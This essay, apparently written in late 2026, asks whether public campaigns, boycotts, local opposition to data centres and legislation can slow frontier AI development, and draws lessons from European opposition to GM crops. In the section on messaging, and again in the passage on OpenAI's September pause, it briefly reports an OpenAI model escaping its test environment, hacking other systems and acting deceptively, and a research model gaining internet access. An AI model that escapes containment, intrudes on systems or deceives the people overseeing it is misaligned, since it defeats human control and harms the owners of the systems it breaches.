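In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter in which it called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of researchers signed it, but no lab stopped. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific demands, and their companies continued developing AI.

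A narrower letter may have achieved more. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. A few months later, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have prompted this, but Google may have planned to give access anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence, which Collier calls a "straw in the wind". Even if the letter worked, it secured testing before release but did not delay the model.

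On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The organisers timed the statement for when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to care about its reputation. Less than three weeks have passed, which is too soon to judge the effect, and there is no sign that Anthropic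 has slowed its training.

Anthropic's decision in February is also awkward for the whole campaign. In the weeks when marchers were asking companies to promise a conditional pause, the company with the strongest reputation for caution withdrew a promise that had not depended on what its rivals did.

### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits that Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes as similar to Anthropic's. A campaign called QuitGPT told people to cancel ChatGPT. It also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president and his wife to a pro-Trump political group, according to The Week's *Why users are mass cancelling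 their ChatGPT subscriptions* (2026).

In response, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day and downloads fell by 13 per cent, according to Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Claude's downloads rose by 51 per cent the same day. A percentage jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of how many people left, though. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this figure includes people who only pledged to stop or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, they would have been fewer than three in every thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products.

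OpenAI did make a concession. WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT* reports that by the Monday, Altman had said the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and was renegotiating it to explicitly rule out domestic surveillance. Given the timing, the backlash is the most likely cause. Much of the backlash was a spontaneous response to the news, but QuitGPT gave it a name and gave people instructions.

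The concession covered how the Pentagon could use the model, not how quickly OpenAI could build the next one. QuitGPT also recommended Claude and Google's Gemini as replacements, alongside smaller services (Euronews, 2026). Boycotters who switched to Claude or Gemini moved their money from one frontier developer to another. The most visible result was that Claude overtook ChatGPT in the App Store (Fortune, 2026). The boycott made sense as a protest about military contracts, but it could not slow the industry.

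Workers have also won limits on how AI is used. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI scripts and digital copies of performers, and the contracts that ended the strikes restrict both. The studios needed the strikers, whereas OpenAI could easily do without a few customers.

### Local opposition to data centres

Frontier models need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often water. Residents in many countries have organised against these data centres. *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion* (Bello, 2026) presents this opposition as a worldwide uprising to protect jobs and water. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the disputes in the United States, counted $18 billion of data centre projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Local opposition was not always the only reason, and a delayed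 project may still go ahead.

Refusing permission for a data centre slows frontier training only if a company would have used the centre's computing power for training and can't find enough elsewhere in time. Many data centres only store files or run existing models. In the best-known cases, the project moved elsewhere or the developer found another way to get permission.

In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. It was already finishing a much larger complex designed to train frontier models in Mount Pleasant, in the same county, and that work continued. There is no reason to think that the residents' objections delayed any model.

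The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project on the same land under county rules. The city's refusal delayed the project and forced the developer to change its cooling plans, but did not end the project. Similarly, Mulberry's attempt to keep out a food irradiation plant had failed because another authority had the final say.

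Refusals in many places could together still slow frontier AI. If suitable sites with enough electricity became scarce, each cancelled project would be harder to replace, and companies would have to choose between training new models and serving existing customers. So far the delays have been small compared with the amount of construction under way. They may have raised costs, but nobody has shown that they postponed a frontier training run.

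Opponents often don't intend to slow AI itself. At OpenAI's office in October, some carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a demand a company could meet by changing its cooling system. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* describes similar concerns about energy at the London march of 5 December (Mills, 2026).

### Bills and laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would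 Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

Campaigners probably influenced this bill. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their research institute in Berkeley. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the bill, introduced seven months later, addressed their main concern. But Sanders was already a critic of large technology companies, and the bill came in the same month as Coxon's warning, so the meeting alone can't explain it.

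The laws that have passed are milder, and none stops a company from training a more powerful model. Specialists did more than grassroots campaigners to shape them. Transformer credits safety advocates working inside government with much of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and with testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a weaker one a year later, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

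### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI interrupted its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported the pause alongside the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The surge in public concern began three weeks later, so it can't have caused the August pause.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause began five days after the Downing Street protest, during the public alarm, so the timing alone would be consistent with OpenAI responding to pressure.

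OpenAI's next steps fit its own explanation better. It removed live internet access from frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, both of which address a containment problem. A company trying to satisfy PauseAI would more likely have promised not to resume until other labs had stopped too, but OpenAI resumed after eleven days. Public pressure may have made it more cautious or more willing to publish what happened, but there is no direct evidence of either.

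### The stages that campaigners have restricted

Campaigners have not restricted AI research or frontier training anywhere. The pauses in training were OpenAI's own decisions and were short. Campaigners have not stopped the release of a frontier model either, though advocates helped win binding rules on testing and disclosure in some places. Construction is the only stage that opponents have blocked outright, and only at particular sites. They have also won some limits on use, in the Hollywood contracts and perhaps in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

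### What the public thinks, and how much it matters to voters

In a poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Most supporters of each party chose "too fast". In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

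Protest can't explain much of the public's unease about AI. In Britain, the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Ada Lovelace Institute surveys that Transformer cites. PauseAI UK's largest protest in that period drew fewer than 50 people. Most of that unease probably comes from using AI, reading about it and worrying about work.

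These polls measure whether people agree that AI is moving too fast, but those who agree may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. Similarly, Europeans were far more likely to pick GM food from a list of concerns than to mention it unprompted. There is little evidence yet that AI decides many votes. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked fairly high. That poll came before the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed the order.

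The AI industry behaves as if elections matter. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose others.

### The argument over a mass movement

For years, people who feared extinction from AI mostly worked quietly in labs, think tanks and government offices. Some now want a mass movement, but others think it would destroy what the quiet work has achieved.

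Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy and the best-known sceptic, thinks the cause's two main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. It would link respectable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". It would also attract people with other complaints, whose preferred policies, such as a moratorium on data centres, might do little to prevent extinction and crowd out more effective measures. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that passionate newcomers who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the specialists, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

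Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. Because experts alone can't match the industry's money, McCoy would ally them with people angry about jobs, surveillance and children's safety. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination and says those who refuse to take them are stuck.

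Sherman's own career shows the risk. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted saying this. The attack on Altman's house was far worse. But politicians were still citing AI researchers with respect in September and November 2026, so the researchers don't seem to have lost their credibility because of the movement's extremists so far.

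Leicht's worry about mixed demands has more support. PauseAI marched in February with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the present harms of AI. PauseAI's global head, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. By winter the two groups were leading separate London marches two weeks apart. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, copyright, privacy and damage to the environment, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. A government could grant much of what the group wants without delaying any frontier model.

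However, Sanders, the populist politician who did most to take up the cause in Congress, put his name to a ban on superintelligence and did not drop extinction in favour of everyday complaints. Politics and Rights Review's *Is the AI Backlash Becoming a New Democratic Movement?* (2026) discusses whether the wider opposition is turning into a lasting movement. That may depend on whether its members can keep agreeing on one demand. PauseAI tries to ensure this by welcoming anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for concern. Its American organising director, Felix De Simone, also wants to keep the issue from becoming partisan, as climate change has.

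Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that even unpopular protesters can help their cause. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but Rogers's organisation found that the campaign drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. She adds that violence can bring down a whole movement.

Miller takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which also faced an entrenched and profitable industry. That campaign combined lobbying by insiders with mass support, as PauseAI would like to do. But the law banning the trade came twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and Miller's supporters believe they have far less time.

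## Whether the same pressures can work on frontier AI

European campaigners got supermarkets to drop GM ingredients and governments to block the planting of GM crops. To slow frontier AI in the same way, AI campaigners would need large buyers that can easily do without the newest models, or officials who can stop a training run by withholding consent, and by December 2026 they had found neither.

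### Harrison's two studies

Charlie Harrison made the main earlier attempt to draw lessons for AI from the GM campaign, in two essays published in 2023. In the longer one, Harrison asked whether protests could bring about a unilateral US pause in AI development within about five years. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and another ten on social movement research, and surveyed six expert historians. Harrison concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to achieve soon.

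The shorter essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates how much protests raised the chance of restraint in other cases. Its estimates include 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's exit from nuclear power and 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each of these estimates. The estimate of 30 to 50 points for Europe's GM moratorium is backed by the longer study, but six historians are too few to confirm a percentage, and Harrison shows no calculation for it.

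Even a correct figure for the effect of protests on GM crops would not carry over to AI, because the effect depends on how likely the outcome was without them. Suppose Europe's moratorium had a 40 per cent chance without protests and an 80 per cent chance with them. Protests then multiplied the odds by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. If a pause in frontier training had only a 2 per cent chance without protests (odds of 1:49), the same sixfold increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 11 per cent.

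Several of Harrison's premises are now out of date. Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause, but Sanders and Casar have since proposed a ban on superintelligence in Congress. Still, they have only one vote each, while the Greens who called for a halt to GM approvals in 1999 were part of the French government. Harrison also thought that AI companies lobbied less than biotechnology companies had. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future, a single network of pro-AI political funds, has now reported raising more than half that amount.

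As of 2023, no shocking event involving AI had led people to protest in the streets. Harrison suggested that a strike by safety researchers might do so. The alarm after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 was close to what Harrison had suggested.

### Who could play the supermarket

Harrison doubted that customers could stop AI development, because developers were already losing money and did not depend on short-term profit, AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover, and many models were free. The point about profit has weakened. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* describes cuts by two of its biggest corporate customers as a challenge to its growth.

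Large customers therefore have some power over developers, but they seem to use it to get a cheaper model. Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*). Such a switch doesn't help a campaign to slow AI, just as campaigners against GM crops would have gained nothing if a supermarket had switched from Monsanto's GM soy to another company's.

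Cloud providers could refuse to rent developers the computing power they need for training. But the biggest providers have a stake in the developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and Google owns DeepMind. European supermarkets had no such stake in Monsanto. Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from their app stores, but people could still reach it through a web browser.

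Insurers might be more useful to campaigners, because they lose money when a client's AI agent does damage. If they refused to cover such damage, companies would be more careful with agents. But insurers would probably respond to insurance claims rather than to protests, and they would mainly affect how companies use models. Investors could refuse to fund the next model, though most people who buy shares in an AI company are presumably betting on its growth.

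Employees have had at least one clear success. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in military drone footage. Within about three months, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. It could afford to lose one contract, and the decision did not slow its research.

Among the German drug companies, protest did the most damage where biotechnology had to compete with chemicals for money. This suggests that protest can do less inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no other business to put the money into. Google, Meta and Microsoft have other businesses, so protest could in principle strengthen managers there who would prefer to spend less on AI.

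### A company asked to give up a frontier model

Tesco could replace its few GM ingredients cheaply in 1999, but a company that gives up a frontier model today could not replace it nearly as cheaply.

A US government order in early 2026 shows what replacing a model involves. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months because it had already built the technology into military systems, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Although the Pentagon was only changing suppliers, some users warned that the switch could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take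 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). This dependence had built up in less than a year, since Anthropic won its Pentagon contract only in July 2025.

Doing without any frontier model would cost more. Take a hypothetical British insurer that has 5 million customers and earns £50 a year from each. Five thousand of its employees use a frontier model to write software and assess claims, which saves each of them two hours a week. At £40 an hour over 46 weeks, the saving is £18.4 million a year. Giving up the model would therefore cost the insurer as much as losing 368,000 customers, or 7 per cent of the total. The ChatGPT boycott of 2026 involved fewer than 0.3 per cent of users, by its organisers' count.

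These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the time saved. If the model saved each employee only ten minutes a week, the insurer would be better off dropping the model once it feared losing 0.6 per cent of its customers. Campaigners therefore have their best chance with companies that gain little from AI, though those companies probably also pay developers the least.

| | A store replacing GM soy in 1999 | A company giving up frontier models |
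|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacement | Low: other soy was available | Low for a rival's model, high for none at all |
| Public exposure | High: the store's name was on the packet | Usually low: customers seldom know which model a company uses |
| Benefit lost | Almost none | Possibly large, and competitors would keep it |

The insurer could also keep using an older model and refuse only newer ones. It would lose less, and the developer would have one fewer customer for its next model, which is closer to what campaigners want. But the insurer would fall behind any rival that upgraded. The European supermarkets avoided this problem in 1999 by forming a buying consortium. A store that stayed outside it gained almost nothing by keeping GM soy, but an insurer that stayed outside a similar agreement on AI could gain a great deal.

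Exposure is higher where customers see the AI's work directly, as in an advertisement, an illustrated book or a talking toy. Campaigners could probably get AI out of some of these products, but most of them would not need the most capable models anyway.

### Who can block a model

The rules on GM crops helped campaigners in a way that the rules on AI mostly don't. A GM crop needed approval before anyone could plant it, so disagreement among EU governments kept it out. Companies can train frontier models without approval, so training continues while politicians disagree.

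| Who decides | What they can do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU governments, on GM planting | Withhold approval across the EU, or ban planting at home | The crop stays out |
| European Commission, on AI | Require changes, restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and impose fines | The model stays on sale |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access to a model | The model stays on sale |
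| US Congress | Ban training or require a licence for it | Training continues |
| A US state | Set rules for developers that work or sell there | Training continues |
| A local authority | Refuse permission for a data centre | Nobody builds on that site |

Local planning is the only entry in the table where an AI developer usually needs permission before going ahead. That probably helps explain why construction is the only stage of AI development that opponents have blocked outright.

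The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Developers must notify the Commission of such models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, and it can require them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

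On paper that is a strong power, but only the Commission holds it. In 1999 five governments could stop GM approvals by refusing their votes, but governments have no such vote on frontier models. Campaigners would have to persuade the Commission to act against a large foreign company, which could provoke a trade dispute like the one the United States brought over GM crops. A national authority may still be able to use other laws, as Italy's data protection regulator did when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Harrison reports that downloads of VPNs, which hide where a user is, then rose by 400 per cent, so many Italians probably got round the block.

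The US government acted faster than any European regulator has. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

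So the executive can take a frontier model off the market in an evening, without a new law. The legal basis was export control, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in how the United States uses such controls. But there is no sign that campaigners played a part in it. The order concerned who could use the models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

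The same government had blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts after it refused to allow certain military uses. A federal judge struck the blacklisting down in August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but an appeals court upheld it in September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). An administration that punishes a developer for limiting military use is unlikely to use its powers to slow the technology down, though a later administration might.

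Congress could ban frontier training, but a bill has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators. Congress never even passed a ban on cloning babies, which hardly any member defended. The ability of a minority to block decisions helped the opponents of GM crops, but in Congress it would help the AI companies.

States can act sooner. California, where several of the leading developers are based, already requires them to publish safety plans. Harrison expects that companies would leave if the state tried to restrict training, as Oracle and Tesla moved their headquarters to Texas. Congress could also override California, as it overrode Vermont within weeks of the state starting to require labels on GM food.

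### Why a ban on use may not reach training

A developer trains a model once, in one or a few data centres, and the result is a file that can be copied and run anywhere in the world. If the EU banned a model, the developer could block European users and keep training its successor in Wisconsin. The ban would affect training only through lost European revenue.

How much that matters depends on the region's share of sales, as it did for crops. American farmers kept planting GM maize after losing most of their small European market, but Monsanto shelved its GM wheat when buyers of most of western Canada's spring wheat said they would refuse GM varieties. No single region outside the United States is likely to matter as much to American AI developers as those buyers did to Canadian farmers.

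AI companies can also separate their markets more easily than grain traders can, because a model that runs in Ohio does not get mixed into a service in France.

The American order of June 2026 had a wider effect because it restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners in time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider ways of checking users' nationality, and a similar order will be less disruptive for companies that adopt such checks.

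A regional rule can still change how developers behave elsewhere, much as Vermont's labelling law affected the sugar market across the United States. The EU's AI Act may spread safety testing beyond Europe, because a developer that has to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it there will probably not release an untested version in America. Developers would have much less reason to apply a European ban in the rest of the world.

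### Moral refusal, injustice and catastrophe as messages

Campaigners can argue that AI is wrong in itself, that companies are imposing it unfairly, or that it may kill everyone. Research on these messages is recent, and most of it measures what people say straight after hearing one.

AI already faces a good deal of moral opposition. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, found that moral language was about as common in American news headlines about AI as in those about GMOs and vaccines. The study covered 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, and moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

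The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said that evidence of benefits would not change their minds. Up to 573 days later, the researchers gave participants a task that AI would have made easier. Those whose earlier moral objections were one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 per cent less.

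That is better evidence than surveys of GM food usually provide, because it links an opinion to later behaviour. But Gray and Schein's objection to the GM surveys applies here too, since people may call AI wrong only because they are convinced that it does harm. Refusing to use AI art also doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so moral refusal looks more likely to restrict particular uses of AI than the training of models.

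Harrison advised campaigners to talk about injustice, because abstract arguments about risk do not bring people onto the streets. GM campaigners had a villain in Monsanto, whereas AI protesters tended to blame an "arms race". Harrison suggested attacking the hypocrisy of executives who warn of extinction while building the technology, and challenging their right to make that decision for everyone else.

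No experiment seems to have tested exactly this message, but one came close. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages about AI, on six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about inequality did poorly, and those about extinction did worst.

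A message about inequality need not accuse anyone, so it doesn't quite fit the injustice Harrison had in mind. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so even the weakest might persuade people on its own. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, and they argue for building a movement around everyday harms. Their focus groups point to a problem with the winning theme. People worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

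The incidents of 2026 may have made warnings of catastrophe more persuasive. In July and August the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to scripts. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

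The second script differed in other ways, and Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, so the incident may not be the only cause of the result. But the result is consistent with the rest of the year, when public alarm grew after reports of actual break-ins.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Soares co-wrote the book, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The study shows that a long discussion can raise risk estimates among newcomers who are already interested, but it provides little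 evidence about people who would never have come.

Jobs may be the best subject for recruiting supporters, but a government can respond to fear of unemployment with retraining or benefits, without restricting AI developers. Engagious found that people supported six safety measures, such as compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but none of the six would pause training. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a hopeful message increased support for regulation the most, while a frightening one had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Campaigners who want a pause will probably have to talk about catastrophe.

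Campaigners do have some advantages. AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies by March 2026, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) noted. Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, and listeners did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Monsanto's 1998 advertising in Britain was received just as badly.

But AI users can judge some benefits for themselves, which British shoppers could not do with GM soy. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which people's acceptance of a use of AI depended more on its perceived benefits than on its perceived risks. Harrison answers that a halt to training new models would leave people with the ones they already have. That answer is sound, although users would still give up improvements they can't yet picture.

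### Money and rivalry between states

Harrison's readers objected most strongly about money and national competition. In a comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Mikhail Samin argued that no earlier campaign had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology politicians considered so important to national competitiveness. Samin compared AI to the railways and thought only a clear scientific consensus about the danger would change politicians' minds.

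Harrison replied that the money companies actually spend is what matters, and put the technology industry's total lobbying at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Samin cited $957 million for the United States alone in 2023, but conceded that only part of it concerned AI. Harrison was right that companies had not spent anything close to tens of billions. But Samin's point about how much companies could spend matters more now, because AI developers have more to lose from a ban than Monsanto ever did and can spend more if a ban looks likely.

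Harrison's examples on rivalry come from nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s, although some politicians thought it vital to national security. In the 1980s President Reagan moved towards arms control against the advice of his security officials, and Harrison credits the Nuclear Freeze movement with adding 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of that change. These cases show that governments sometimes limit a technology they consider strategic. But there were doubts in Sweden about the military value of a Swedish bomb, and the treaties that followed Reagan's change left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each.

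GM crops, irradiation and cloning offer little guidance on rivalry between countries, because no government feared that a rival would gain decisive power from them. The nearest parallel is the UN's attempt to ban research cloning, which failed partly because Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to do the research. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups likewise worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated its own AI, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

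### Success does not track danger

Campaigners did best against GM crops, which the US National Academies later found no riskier to eat than conventional ones. They contributed least to the bans on reproductive cloning, the only one of the three technologies that scientists judged too dangerous to use. A successful campaign against a technology is therefore no evidence that the technology is dangerous, and campaigners who are right about a danger may still fail.

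Retailers under pressure drop products that few people value, however safe those products are, and keep the valuable ones. If pressure works the same way on AI, it will remove AI-generated pictures from packaging long before it delays a frontier model.

Geoffrey Miller, who supports a pause in AI but disagrees with the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power, told Harrison that people can still learn tactics from movements with mistaken goals. That is reasonable, but some tactics work just as well when the goal is mistaken. Samin feared that loud and inaccurate claims would lead politicians to dismiss the scientific case for concern, or to restrict useful AI and miss the dangerous kind.

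### Restrictions that stop at a border

GM farming continued in the Americas despite Europe's restrictions, partly to feed European livestock. When Samin pointed out that Europe imports GM crops, Harrison said this was new information. This is an important gap in the comparison with frontier AI, because Europe, the precedent for stopping a technology, kept buying the crops it declined to grow.

For some of the campaigners' aims, it did not matter if the work moved abroad. A French ban on GM oilseed rape still prevents it from crossing with wild plants in France. But if a frontier model could escape human control or help somebody make a biological weapon, people in France would be in danger wherever the developer had trained it. Moving the work to a country with weaker safety rules could leave them worse off.

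Michael Dello, another of Harrison's readers, also saw a difficulty with timing. People had used GM crops, CFCs and nuclear weapons for years before anyone restricted them, but he noted that it might be too late to object to very powerful AI after its first use. He thought a better parallel was experiments in cooling the planet. Harvard researchers had planned to test equipment in Sweden for spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, wrote an open letter against the test, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put it on hold. Harrison estimates that the protest added 30 to 60 percentage points to the chance of cancellation.

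In that case, opponents stopped a technology at the research stage, which none of the campaigns against GM crops, irradiation or cloning managed worldwide. But the target was a university with little money at stake. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading work.

Frontier training is more concentrated than GM farming. Millions of farmers in many countries plant GM crops, while Miller describes the race towards human-level AI as the work of a few thousand researchers at a handful of companies in a few cities. Most of the leading companies are American, so a US law against frontier training would cover a far larger share of the activity than Europe's restrictions ever did of GM farming. But it would not bind developers in China, and American companies might try to move. Harrison argues that even a short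 delay could be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer.
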